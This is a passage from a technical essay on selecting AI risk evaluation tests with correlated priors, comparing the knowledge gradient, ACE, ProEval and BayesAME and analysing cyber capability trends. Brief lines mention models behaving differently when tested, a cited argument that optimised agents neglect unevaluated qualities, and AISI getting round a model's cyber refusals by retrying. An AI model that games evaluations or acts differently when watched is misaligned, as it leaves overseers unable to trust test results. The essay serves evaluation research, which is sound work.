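where κ ranged from 0.05 to 1. At the lowest value, neighbouring arms have a correlation of 0.95, and even the first and last arms have a slight one. At the highest value, neighbours have a correlation of 0.37 and arms further apart are almost unrelated. The noise variance was 1, rewards were discounted over an infinite horizon, and each result was an average over 40,000 runs.

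Every policy updated its beliefs with the true correlations, but only the correlated knowledge gradient also used them to choose the next arm. The independent version used the same updated means and variances but calculated its scores as if a pull would change only the estimate for the pulled arm.

The correlated version did clearly worse than the independent one. The Gittins index, which also ignores correlation when it chooses, did best of all, although it is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. When Edwards and colleagues removed the correlations from the updates as well, performance was much worse in every case. They don't show the figures, but this agrees with the single-test example above, where most of the benefit of correlations came from using them in the updates.

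The paper concludes that using correlations in the choice brought at best a small gain, which didn't justify the extra computation. This seems too favorable to the correlated version, since the experiment found a loss.

### Why the studies disagree

Edwards and colleagues note that Frazier, Powell and Dayanik found the correlated version stronger when only the final choice counts, and say it isn't clear exactly why this didn't carry over to bandit problems. They point out that correlations fade as results come in, so they matter most over short horizons, and that ten arms may be too few for correlation to affect the choice much. A policy's general faults can also hide the effect of correlation. For example, if a policy explores too much, any change that makes it greedier may improve its results, even if the change has nothing to do with correlation.

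The difference between the two kinds of problem probably also matters. The knowledge gradient assumes that no more learning will follow the next test. That is correct for the final test in ranking and selection, but always wrong in a bandit problem with an infinite horizon. The multiplier in the formula then gives a large weight to a value based on that false assumption.

Noise is another possible reason. With independent arms, Edwards and colleagues found that the knowledge gradient was weakest when the noise variance was about one to ten times the prior variance. It comes closer to the best policy when a single measurement is more precise than that. Their correlated experiment used a noise variance equal to the prior variance, the low end of that range. A cyber test with 100 independent tasks is much more precise, with a noise variance of about 0.048 on the log-odds scale and a typical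 prior variance of 1. Edwards and colleagues didn't repeat the correlated experiment with more precise measurements, so it's unclear whether the result would change.

The 2009 and 2016 results therefore conflict less than they seem to. The methods that lost in 2009 ignored correlations, so better updating could explain the whole gain. In the discounted bandit problems of 2016, every policy updated its beliefs in the same way, and using correlations to choose made the results worse. An AI evaluator who wants a good decision at the end is closer to the 2009 setting. But the two-test example shows that using correlations to choose can still make results worse in that setting, so comparing small sets of tests is safer than relying on the score for a single test.

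The extra computation is a serious problem for a website that must choose among thousands of advertisements in a fraction of a second, but not for an evaluator choosing among 20 tests that each take days.

### A problem with rare successes

Edwards and colleagues found a different weakness that is relevant to tests in which a model rarely succeeds. When results are yes or no, the knowledge gradient can choose what they call a dominated action, an arm with both a lower expected reward and less left to learn than another arm.

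Suppose arm 1 has an estimated success rate of 1/10, and arm 2 has an estimated rate of 1/12 based on slightly more evidence. The beliefs are independent beta distributions. A failure on arm 1 lowers its estimate to 1/11, which is still above 1/12, and a success raises it. Arm 1 looks best after either result, so its knowledge gradient is zero. A success on arm 2 would raise its estimate to 2/13, or about 15%, and put it ahead. Arm 2 therefore has a positive knowledge gradient, and the rule picks it whenever γ is above about 0.79, even though arm 1 would be the better choice for both immediate reward and learning.

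The cause is that when success is rare, one success moves an estimate a lot and one failure hardly moves it. The rule values the leading arm by how far its estimate could fall and the other arms by how far theirs could rise. In experiments with γ at 0.98, this mistake did more harm as expected success rates fell, until the knowledge gradient did worse than a greedy policy, which always picks the arm with the highest estimate. Forbidding dominated actions removed much of the loss.

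Normally distributed results don't cause dominated actions because they have no upper or lower limit and are equally likely to fall on either side of the forecast. An AI evaluator faces the greatest risk when choosing individual tasks that the model almost always fails. Valuing a whole batch of tasks together, as recommended earlier for pass-or-fail tests, reduces this risk.

### How AI risk evaluation differs

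Most of these experiments measure how well a method finds the best alternative. A developer who sets a separate safeguard for each capability has a different aim, and the earlier comparison of decisions showed that correlation affects the value of testing differently in that case. We therefore can't use a method's advantage in finding the best alternative to estimate how much such a developer would gain.

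An evaluator may also have only five tests before a release decision, whereas Mes and colleagues ran their transport experiment for up to 5,000 measurements. The early part of each experiment is therefore the most relevant. Correlated methods had their largest advantage over independent ones in that part, but the prior also has the most influence then, as the correlated knowledge gradient's poor start in the wind experiment by Qu and colleagues shows.

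In the simulations, each repeated measurement has a new, independent error with a known variance, so the average of enough repeats approaches the true value. In AI evaluation, rerunning the same cyber tasks on the same model does not remove errors caused by the choice of tasks or by weak elicitation. A method that performs well in simulation by returning to the most promising alternatives might therefore waste tests in AI evaluation, unless the evaluator has included these shared errors in the joint prior.

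The experimenter also knows the true values and often draws them from the same prior that the method uses. Edwards and colleagues did this throughout their study, and Mes and colleagues gave the correlated knowledge gradient the exact covariance that had generated their random functions. No AI evaluator has a prior that accurate. If a developer holds back a model after a worrying result, nobody may ever find out whether releasing it would have caused harm, so the evaluator can't calculate the opportunity cost even afterwards.

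## Results in the evaluation of language models

With ordinary benchmarks, researchers can measure a method's error by running a language model on every question and checking how well the method estimates the full score from only a few of the results. Three recent systems, ACE, ProEval and BayesAME, make such estimates using joint priors with correlated beliefs. None of them uses the knowledge gradient, but their experiments show how much correlations help with real language models.

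### ACE: choosing among mathematical capabilities

Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) introduce ACE in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*. They had a language model, o4-mini, divide mathematics into ten areas and 78 capabilities, such as solving differential equations, and write 80 to 120 tasks for each capability, 8,529 in total. Each test in ACE covers a whole capability, whereas ProEval and BayesAME select single questions, so ACE's tests are more like risk evaluations.

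The prior is a Gaussian process over text embeddings of the capability descriptions. A method called t-SNE first reduces each embedding from 512 numbers to two. t-SNE keeps near neighbours together but does not reliably preserve larger distances, so the prior's correlations between distant capabilities are less trustworthy.

Afkanpour and colleagues compared two selection rules. One tests the capability with the largest variance, Σ_xx. The other aims for the smallest total variance over all capabilities. For a fixed covariance matrix, this means choosing the test with the largest value of

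Σ_i σ̃_i(x)²

Unlike the largest-variance rule, the total-variance rule accounts for spillover. In the earlier example with cyber, autonomy and AI research, every variance is 1, so the three tests tie under the largest-variance rule. The sum of squared updates is 1.82 for the autonomy test and 1.64 for each of the others, so the total-variance rule selects the autonomy test first.

The researchers scored the model o3-mini on all 78 capabilities. They let the rules choose from half of these and used the other half to check the predictions. Both rules began with two capabilities picked at random. The total-variance rule reduced the average posterior standard deviation faster, but the prediction errors fell at about the same rate under both rules. Results were similar for other models.

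Lower posterior variance is weak evidence for the total-variance rule, because the rule is designed to reduce it. A Gaussian process computes that variance from its fitted parameters and from which capabilities have results, so a low variance does not prove that the predictions are good. If two rules produce the same errors and one gives a lower variance, that rule may simply be closer to overconfidence. On an artificial function with a known shape, the total-variance rule reduced both the error and the uncertainty faster. The main experiments compare the two rules only with each other, so they don't show whether either rule beats testing capabilities in random order.

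ACE's scores also share a source of error, because the same model wrote the tasks, solved them and checked the solutions. The researchers examined 180 tasks by hand. The automatic check had accepted 159 of them, only one of which had a wrong solution, and had rejected 14 tasks with correct solutions. They also found that many tasks within a capability were alike, so 100 tasks probably give less information than 100 independent ones would.

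### ProEval: learning the covariance from earlier models

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind, selects individual benchmark questions to estimate a model's average score. If earlier models have answered the same questions, its prior uses their average result on each question as the mean and the sample covariance of their results as Σ. For a new benchmark without earlier results, the prior is a Gaussian process over text embeddings of the questions. The evaluator can tune this Gaussian process on other benchmarks.

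ProEval chooses the question that leaves the least variance in the average score, which is the average of all the θ_i. As in classical experimental design, an evaluator can choose a whole batch of questions before running any of them.

The experiments covered 16 models and nine benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and safety judgments. In the paper's headline result, which is for one model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) on four benchmarks, ProEval estimated the full score to within one percentage point with 8 to 65 times fewer questions than the other methods needed. With a prior from earlier models' scores, one or two questions were often enough.

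An estimate that needs only one or two answers comes almost entirely from the prior, which means Gemini 2.5 Flash performed much as the earlier models would suggest. Such an estimate is useful for a developer who runs the same benchmark on every new version, but a risk evaluator is mainly worried about a model that does not resemble its predecessors. The evaluator also wouldn't know when the estimate had come within one point, because checking that requires the full score.

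Huang and colleagues also ran each prior with randomly selected questions, so we can separate the benefit of updating beliefs from that of choosing questions. The next table shows the average error for Gemini 2.5 Flash over the nine benchmarks, in percentage points, when each method could use 1% of the questions.

| Source of the prior | Random questions | Questions chosen to reduce variance |
|---|---|---|
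| No prior, plain average of the answers | 6.7 | |
| Earlier models' scores | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Tuned text embeddings | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Untuned text embeddings | 9.2 | 10.6 |

With a prior based on earlier models' scores, the error falls from 6.7 to 1.5 points. The prior alone accounts for 78% of this improvement, and the choice of questions accounts for the rest. With a prior based on text embeddings, choosing the questions increases the average error. Variance reduction relies on the covariances in the prior, so if they are wrong, it can pick questions that are little help in predicting performance on the rest of the benchmark. One target model and nine benchmarks are not much evidence, and a few very poor results have a large effect on these averages. Still, the averages don't support the paper's statement that ProEval's variants consistently beat the other methods, except for the variants that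 use earlier models' scores.

Embeddings are the only option for a new benchmark, which is a common situation in risk evaluation. In that setting, ProEval with untuned embeddings beat random sampling on six of the nine benchmarks. Its average error was still slightly higher than that of random sampling, at 7.1 points, because its estimate was off by 26 points on a set of safety judgments about conversations. In a small additional experiment, a prior learned from text conversations reduced the error on a set of safety judgments about images from 11.1 to 5.5 points with 15 samples. Correlations can therefore extend across different kinds of input, but this needs to be checked in each case.

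Earlier models help only if they resemble the new one. For some pairs of models, a badly matched prior increased the error by up to 100 times. ProEval therefore groups models by their scores on other benchmarks and builds the prior from the new model's group. If the group has fewer than three models, ProEval gives no estimate. This precaution is sensible, but even three models are very few for estimating a covariance matrix. The paper proves a bound on the estimate's error, but the bound is informative only when there are more earlier models than questions. The experiments had at most 15 earlier models, so the evidence for ProEval's accuracy comes from the measurements rather than the proof.

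ProEval has a separate rule for finding failures, which uses the same prior but chooses different questions than the rule for estimating the average. Among the questions that the model will probably get wrong, it picks the one with the most uncertain result. In a fixed set of questions that require implicit reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 46% to 48% of the questions chosen this way, compared with 17% of those chosen at random.

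### BayesAME: groups of questions with the same history

*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Imperial College London, also estimates a benchmark score from part of the questions, but stops automatically once it has used enough of them.

BayesAME puts questions into the same group if every earlier model, which the paper calls a reference model, got the same result on them. Each group has one unknown ability θ_b. Its prior mean is the average result of the reference models, and the covariance between two groups is

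Σ_bb' = α exp(−β d_bb')

For pass-or-fail results, d_bb' is the share of reference models that passed the questions in one group and failed those in the other. If β is 1, the correlation is 0.82 when a fifth of the reference models differ in this way and 0.37 when all of them do. BayesAME refits α and β after every 50 questions, so the new model's results affect how strong the assumed correlations are.

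BayesAME picks the next question by information gain, defined as half the logarithm of the ratio of the full score's variance before the answer to its variance after. When beliefs are normally distributed, this ranks the questions in the same order as how much they reduce the variance of the full score. BayesAME stops when the estimate has changed little over the last 30 questions and the 95% interval is narrower than a limit the user sets.

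Cordero Encinar and colleagues tried several refinements that did not help. Choosing two or five questions together gave about the same accuracy as choosing one at a time, so looking only one step ahead did little harm here. A model on the log-odds scale did worse than the ordinary normal model because of the approximations it needed. They tested this only on single questions, and log-odds may still work for whole tests, where the approximations are less severe. Adding text embeddings of the questions brought no tangible improvement. Together with ProEval's results, this suggests that evaluators should estimate correlations from earlier models' results when they have them, and use text similarity only when they don't.

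BayesAME can also test several new models at once. It assumes that the models' abilities are weighted sums of shared hidden patterns, so an answer from one model can change the estimates for another. After asking every model a random 10% of the questions, it takes the models in turn and picks the most informative question for each. With ten highly correlated models, this needed fewer questions than evaluating each model separately. With ten randomly selected models, it did slightly worse than separate evaluation, because it used some of the answers to learn correlations that were very weak. An evaluator could expect a benefit when testing several versions of one model, but probably not when testing models from unrelated developers.

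### When the new model is stronger than the old ones

Cordero Encinar and colleagues tested their method on seven benchmarks, with between 44 and 448 models for each. In the easier setting, they chose the ten target models at random. In the harder one, they used the ten best models as targets and left out the next 20% to create a gap in ability between the targets and the reference models. This setting more closely resembles evaluating a new frontier model.

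The BayesAME paper adapts ProEval to the same task and criticizes how it defines the score. ProEval estimates the average of the hidden abilities θ_i, whereas the actual score is the average of the answers. In BayesAME, each answer replaces the prediction for its question, so the estimate equals the true score once the model has answered every question. ProEval's estimate can remain wrong even when few questions are left.

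ProEval can underestimate a stronger model that succeeds where earlier models failed. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and every earlier model failed the same 30. Their results on these questions do not vary, so the sample covariance is zero and the prior treats failure as certain. If a new model answers all 100 questions correctly, ProEval's formula still predicts failure on those 30, and the estimate stays near 70%. BayesAME gives every group some variance and counts the correct answers, so it reports 100%. In a dangerous capability evaluation, an evaluator would most want to watch the tasks that all earlier models failed.

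The table shows the results for the strongest models on three benchmarks. Each figure is a weighted sum of the errors over all sample sizes, with more weight on larger samples, and lower is better. In the last two rows, the score for each question is the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.

| Benchmark and type of score | Plain average, random questions | BayesAME, random questions | BayesAME, chosen questions | ProEval |
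|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pass or fail | 81.7 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 418.1 |
| BBH, pass or fail | 52.6 | 42.0 | 38.4 | 601.0 |
| GPQA, probability | 56.6 | 40.8 | 40.4 | 313.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, probability | 40.8 | 31.1 | 26.8 | 570.8 |

Across all the benchmarks in this setting, ProEval's error was 5 to 16 times that of a plain average of random answers. The comparison is less favourable to ProEval than normal use would be, because the researchers switched off the rule that makes it abstain on models unlike the earlier ones. The measure also emphasises large samples, while ProEval's main advantage is with very small ones. But ProEval was also worse than the plain average in nearly all the tests with ordinary target models, so the objection to its estimator does not depend only on the missing rule.

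On the five benchmarks with both types of score, BayesAME and the plain average had lower errors with probabilities than with pass-or-fail results, but this was not true of every method. The two sets of errors are not strictly comparable, because the average probability is a different quantity from the share of correct answers. An outside evaluator may also lack access to a model's probabilities, and many risk evaluations end in an action, with no single right answer whose probability could be measured.

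### Does choosing the questions beat random sampling?

BayesAME is partly a reply to Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. According to Cordero Encinar and colleagues, that paper casts doubt on whether it is useful to choose questions non-randomly. It also found that the average of a random sample is hard to beat when new models are outside the range of the earlier ones.

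Cordero Encinar and colleagues say their results overturn these claims. Their evidence against the claim about averages is strong. With half of the available reference models, BayesAME beat the plain average in all 24 combinations of benchmark, score type and target models that the paper reports. Zhang and colleagues had already used random sampling with a regression-based correction, and this method also beat the plain average every time once Cordero Encinar and colleagues added a Bayesian prior.

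The case for choosing the questions is more limited, since BayesAME itself samples at random in eight of the 24 combinations. It does so whenever too many questions have identical histories. The earlier results then give no reason to prefer one of these questions to another, yet the new model may pass some and fail others. The researchers found that actively choosing questions biases the estimate if nearly all questions have a unique history but a large group shares the same one. With pass-or-fail scores, BayesAME sampled at random in seven of 12 combinations, including all those for three benchmarks.

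When it samples at random from such groups, BayesAME estimates the full score as

average answer in the sample + average prediction for the benchmark − average prediction for the sample

If a model answers 62% of the sampled questions correctly, but its predicted accuracy is 60% on the sample and 55% on the whole benchmark, the sample was probably easier than the whole benchmark. Subtracting the 5-point difference between the predictions gives an estimate of 57%. The correlations therefore improve the estimate even though they aren't used to choose the questions.

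In the other 16 combinations, active selection reduced the error by 1% to 27% compared with using BayesAME's own prior with random questions. The prior accounted for 64% to 98% of the total improvement over the plain average, with a median of 74%, close to the 78% in the ProEval results. As in the earlier three-question example, most of the benefit of correlated beliefs comes from updating the estimates, and a smaller part from choosing what to measure.

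A poor rule for selecting questions can increase error much more than a good one can reduce it. One older method picks questions to cover the range of earlier results and weights each one by how many others resemble it. With pass-or-fail scores, its error was 7 to 28 times that of the plain random average.

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, combine active and random selection. Their method, Factorized Active Querying, uses a factor model to predict each answer, then draws the next question at random but gives informative questions a higher probability. If question x comes up, with a result z_x of 1 or 0, the estimate of the full score is

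average of all p̂_j + (z_x − p̂_x) / (N q_x)

Here p̂_j is the predicted chance of a correct answer to question j, N is the number of questions and q_x is the probability of drawing question x. Averaged over the possible draws, the second term equals the average gap between the answers and the predictions. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the factor model is wrong. If the true chances p_x were known, the best q_x would be proportional to √(p_x(1 − p_x)), so a question with a 50% chance would be drawn about five times as often as one with a 99% chance.

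Wu and colleagues learned the factors from 2,200 models and tested the method on another 2,200 released later. With complete results for the earlier models, the method gave intervals as narrow as those from four to five times as many uniformly sampled questions. The gain over the best alternative at each sample size was a factor of 1.8 to 2.4. The 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, with no clear decline for newer models. With only 0.1% of the earlier results, the advantage was small and disappeared in the largest samples.

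This is the best evidence of the four that active selection can work on later models without relying on a correct prior. But its guarantee requires many draws, and the smallest sample in these experiments had more than 200 questions. An evaluator who can run only five tests cannot expect random errors to average out, so the estimates will depend on the prior however the evaluator chooses the tests.

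### Estimating a score and informing a decision

ACE, ProEval and BayesAME all value a test by how much it reduces uncertainty about performance, not by whether its result could change a decision. That is reasonable for describing a model with little testing. Under the conditions described earlier, variance reduction also gives the same ranking as the knowledge gradient for a single decision that depends only on the average score. Most risk evaluations, however, involve more than one decision or relevant quantity.

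In the example with cyber, autonomy and AI research, ACE's rule starts with the autonomy test, and ProEval's and BayesAME's rules would too if they treated the average of the three levels as the score. None of these rules uses the payoffs, so each would make the same choice for a developer who can impose any combination of safeguards and for one who must pick exactly one safeguard, even though the autonomy test is almost worthless to the second developer.

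Stopping rules have the same problem. Suppose separate safeguards for cyber and autonomy become worthwhile at a true score of 50%. The cyber estimate is 30% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the autonomy estimate is 49% with a standard deviation of 2 points. An evaluator who wants every 95% interval to be at most 10 points wide would continue testing cyber, whose interval is almost 16 points wide, and stop testing autonomy, whose interval is about 8. If each safeguard's net benefit is proportional to the true score minus 50%, even a perfect cyber measurement would be worth less than a millionth of a point, while a perfect autonomy measurement would be worth about 0.4 points because the true autonomy score could easily be on either side of 50%.

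A precise score can also leave the decision as uncertain as before. BayesAME's target is the score on the benchmark, so its variance is zero once the answer to every question is known. Its model does not include the gap between the benchmark and the real risk, so no stopping rule based on the score can indicate when the evaluator should switch to a different kind of test.

Kher and colleagues run each prompt several times to estimate a quantity closer to what a decision needs, the number of prompts for which the chance of the desired behaviour is above a threshold, such as 95%. Their rule picks the prompt whose next run should most reduce the variance of this count. It gives few runs to prompts that are clearly on one side of the threshold, even if their exact probability is uncertain. On two benchmarks for AI agents, the rule needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than giving every prompt the same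 number. It had little advantage on a set of harmful requests because the model treated nearly all of them the same way.

The threshold makes this rule more relevant to safety than one that estimates an average. But the prompts have independent priors, so testing one doesn't change beliefs about the others. Like the reward in Xie and Frazier's ambulance example, the rule also ignores how far each prompt is from the threshold. And it would keep refining the count after the decision was clear, for example if the developer would block release at five unsafe prompts and the evaluator had already found 20.

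Afkanpour and colleagues acknowledge that a different aim would need a different selection rule, and suggest an upper confidence bound for finding the capabilities at which a model excels. An evaluator could keep the joint prior from any of these systems and replace only the selection rule. For ACE, someone would have to supply payoffs for the 78 capabilities, but computing the knowledge gradient from the same means and covariances would then take only a small change to the software.

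### What a trial on risk evaluations would need

To test the knowledge gradient on whole risk evaluations, researchers would need results from a set of models that were all given the same tests, for example on cyber operations, autonomy, biology and AI research. They could then hide the results and reveal them one at a time, using each selection rule to pick the next one. They would also need to know how much staff time and money each test took, which developers rarely publish in a form that others can compare.

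Decision makers would have to write down the available actions and payoffs before anyone saw the results. Several sets of payoffs would be better than one, since the ranking of tests can depend on the payoffs. The researchers should build the joint prior from older models and try the rules on newer, stronger ones. Otherwise, the trial would repeat the easier setting in the BayesAME experiments, where ProEval's weakness on stronger models was much less visible.

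The true level of risk would still be unknown, so the trial would need a substitute. It could use a separate, more intensive assessment, in which experts spend weeks getting the best performance out of each model. This would be a better reference than the decision an evaluator would make with all the test results, because an error shared by the tests, such as weak elicitation, would affect that decision too. The loss from a selection rule is then the payoff of the decision based on the intensive assessment minus the payoff of the decision based on the few tests the rule selected.

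To find out where any gain comes from, the comparison should include these methods:

- a fixed order chosen by experts, with independent beliefs
- the same fixed order, with correlated beliefs
- a random order, with correlated beliefs
- variance reduction, with correlated beliefs
- the knowledge gradient for one test at a time
- the value of small sets of tests, with the same correlated beliefs

All the methods with correlated beliefs should use the same prior and noise variances. The results after one to five tests matter most, because few evaluators can run more before a release decision.

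The number of models is likely to be the hardest requirement to meet. The three-question example gives a rough idea of how many models researchers would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level. With a single cyber test, using the result to update all three estimates instead of one raises the average payoff by 0.357, which would take about 65 models to detect. Choosing the autonomy test instead of the cyber test adds only 0.049, and the payoff for any one model varies a lot by chance, so detecting that gain would take well over a thousand models.

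Far fewer models than that have been through a full set of risk evaluations. A realistic trial could therefore show whether correlated beliefs improve decisions, but probably not whether the knowledge gradient is better than variance reduction for choosing tests. Researchers could get more information from each model by focusing on cases where the two rules differ strongly, such as when a developer has to pick one safeguard.

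Researchers could also rehearse the trial with ordinary benchmarks, using the results that Wu and colleagues have released for more than 4,400 models on six datasets. They could treat each dataset as one expensive test, invent a safeguard threshold for each, and compare the decisions that different selection rules lead to. Many of these models are probably variants of the same few base models, so the effective sample size is smaller. This would test the rules on real correlations between capabilities, but not on correlations that involve dangerous capabilities.

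## Test the assumed correlations and guard against wrong ones

The correlations that matter most for a risk evaluation have the least data. Dozens of models have scores in both coding and mathematics, but far fewer have been tested on both cyber operations and AI research. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much damage a wrong correlation could do and how to detect one.

### What a wrong correlation costs

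We can vary the correlation in the example with separate safeguards for cyber, autonomy and AI research. Let autonomy have a correlation of r with each of the other two, and let cyber and AI research have a correlation of r². The means are still 0, −0.4 and 0, every variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. The knowledge gradients are

KG(autonomy) = 0.192 + 0.714r

KG(cyber) = 0.357(1 + r²) + 0.894r f(−0.447/r)

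and the AI research test has the same value as the cyber test.

| r | Cyber test | Autonomy test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.357 | 0.192 |
| 0.11 | 0.361 | 0.270 |
| 0.34 | 0.411 | 0.435 |
| 0.5 | 0.491 | 0.549 |
| 0.8 | 0.714 | 0.763 |

The autonomy test ranks first as long as r is above about 0.28. The earlier partial correlation was 0.11 for an evaluator who knows the model's general level exactly and 0.34 for one who knows it nearly exactly. These values fall on opposite sides of 0.28, so a small disagreement about how well standard benchmarks measure general capability is enough to change which test ranks first.

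If the evaluator assumes a correlation of 0.8 and the truth is 0.11, the autonomy test is worth 0.270 instead of the expected 0.763. The cyber test would be worth 0.361 to an evaluator who knew the true correlation, but only 0.279 to one who still assumed 0.8, because a high cyber result would lead that evaluator to an autonomy safeguard for which there was almost no evidence. Nearly all of the loss from 0.361 to 0.270 therefore comes from misreading the result, and very little from picking the wrong test.

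The greater danger is that untested questions look settled. Suppose the autonomy result is 2 below its forecast. With an assumed correlation of 0.8, the evaluator lowers the cyber estimate to −1.28 and calculates a 3% chance that cyber capability is above its threshold. If the true correlation is 0.11, the estimate should be −0.18 and the chance 43%. The evaluator then values a cyber test at 0.002 instead of 0.274, and so skips the test that could have exposed the error.

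Understating a correlation mostly wastes tests. If r is 0.8 but the evaluator treats the questions as unrelated, two tests are worth 0.714, compared with 0.888 under the right correlations, and three are worth 0.906. The estimates are less certain than they could be, but no question looks settled until it has been tested.

Assuming independence can understate the risk when the harm depends on several capabilities together. Before any test, an evaluator who assumes independence puts the chance that the three capability levels add up to more than 4 at 0.6%, but with the right correlations it is 5%. Independence is therefore not a safe default for a single release decision.

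### Why correlations may fail for the newest models

Developers can train a model for one skill. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* mentions GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that OpenAI modified for security work and offered to vetted experts. Such training could raise cyber capability with little effect on, say, biology, and a prior based on ordinary models would then predict cyber capability poorly.

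However, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks cyberattack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. If that is the main cause, the correlations should persist, at least until a developer trains specifically for security.

New tools and higher limits on tokens (units of text) can change the correlation between tests. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. AISI allows up to 100 million in its simulated network attacks and finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits. A correlation estimated from tests with low token limits may therefore be wrong for an attacker who can use more tokens.

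Safeguards can weaken the correlation between scores even when the underlying capabilities remain correlated. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering. AISI got round the refusals by repeating the attempts. A stronger filter that covered only cyber tasks would lower the cyber score and leave the autonomy score unchanged.

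Saturation makes correlations unreliable because it hides differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks in early comparisons, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Newer, harder benchmarks revealed the gap.

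A domain may also be too broad to treat as one question. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a vulnerability from developing an exploit for it. Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development, but it is unclear how much better it was at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget. The 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked reported far more serious vulnerabilities after the model's release, but spending on finding them also rose sharply. The model found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms.

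Some abilities may lag behind a model's general level. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game.

Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that optimised agents put too little effort into qualities that nobody evaluates.

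### A possible case from 2026

AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each cyber task, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

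Epoch AI found something similar with an index of about 15 cyber benchmarks. On that index, it estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Epoch AI's general index shows no such jump for GPT-5.5. The best scores on that index have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and the trend was at 160.1 when GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, about a month behind the trend. The stronger GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, well inside the trend's 90% prediction interval of 157.2 to 164.8.

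The general index may have moved more than this suggests, because the trend line was fitted to 13 record-setting models, including GPT-5.5 Pro itself. A straight line fitted to only the 11 earlier models predicts 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro's release date. The model scored 2.3 points higher, which is about two months of progress.

Mythos Preview was the larger surprise in cyber, but it has no score in Epoch AI's general data. Anthropic has scored it on an internal version of the index, which includes extra benchmarks of its own, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. If Mythos Preview was equally far ahead in general capability, its cyber results would be evidence for a strong correlation.

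The cyber estimates are also imprecise at this level. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, so the suite can't show where either model would start to fail. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

AISI also notes that METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, close to its own 4.7 months for cyber. This makes a common cause more plausible, but two capabilities can grow at the same rate even if their forecast errors are uncorrelated.

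A single model gives only one pair of departures from forecast. If a model's general score matched its forecast and its cyber score was two standard deviations above forecast, that cyber score would be about 20 times as likely under a correlation of 0.11 as under 0.8. Nobody has enough data on cyber forecasts to say whether GPT-5.5's result was that unusual. The result is a good reason to give cyber capability more variance of its own, but not to set its correlation with the general level to zero. It provides no direct evidence about the correlation between cyber and AI research, since it doesn't include a departure from forecast in AI research.

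AISI's July 2026 analysis covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI tested only cyber capabilities and warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn".

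That inference would have been roughly right here. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The warning still applies to building the joint prior, because cyber results alone can't show how strongly cyber correlates with, for example, biology.

### Checks in order

**Held-out evaluations of earlier models can test the assumed correlations.** The evaluator hides one result for an earlier model, forecasts it from that model's other results, and repeats this for every model and evaluation. The evaluator should compare these forecasts with a baseline that uses only the release date and general benchmark scores, to see whether the other evaluations improve the predictions. Epoch AI publishes curves that give the expected score on each benchmark for any value of its general index,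 which would be a convenient baseline.

The expected drop in forecast error depends on the assumed correlation. If both capabilities have a variance of 1 and both tests have a noise variance of 0.25, a correlation of 0.8 should reduce the average squared error by 41%, compared with less than 1% for a correlation of 0.11. If the evaluator assumed 0.8 and the forecasts barely improve, the assumed correlation is too high.

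DeepSeek V4-Pro is a small example of what this check can reveal. It scores 149.2 on Epoch AI's general index, close to Opus 4.5 (150.0) and above Claude Sonnet 4.5 (146.9). AISI found it comparable to Opus 4.5 on narrow cyber tasks, as one would expect from those scores, but it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 in the simulated network attack. AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, but an evaluator might reasonably treat short cyber tasks and long attacks as separate questions.

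**Holding out the newest models is a fairer test than holding out random ones.** With a random split, the prior can include models released after the one it has to predict. The fairer method is to build the prior from models released before a certain date, predict the next release, add its results to the prior and repeat. The GPT-5.5 Pro calculation shows the effect of excluding the predicted model, which was 1.6 points above a trend line that included it and 2.3 points above one that didn't. BayesAME's experiments on stronger models used the same idea.

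If the forecasts fail for the newest models, an evaluator can restrict the prior to similar models or make no estimate, as Huang and colleagues do with ProEval. Cordero Encinar and colleagues suggest a less strict version that gives more weight to earlier models that more closely resemble the new one.

**Compare standardised surprises with a normal distribution.** For each held-out result y, with forecast m and forecast variance v, the evaluator computes

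z = (y − m)/√v

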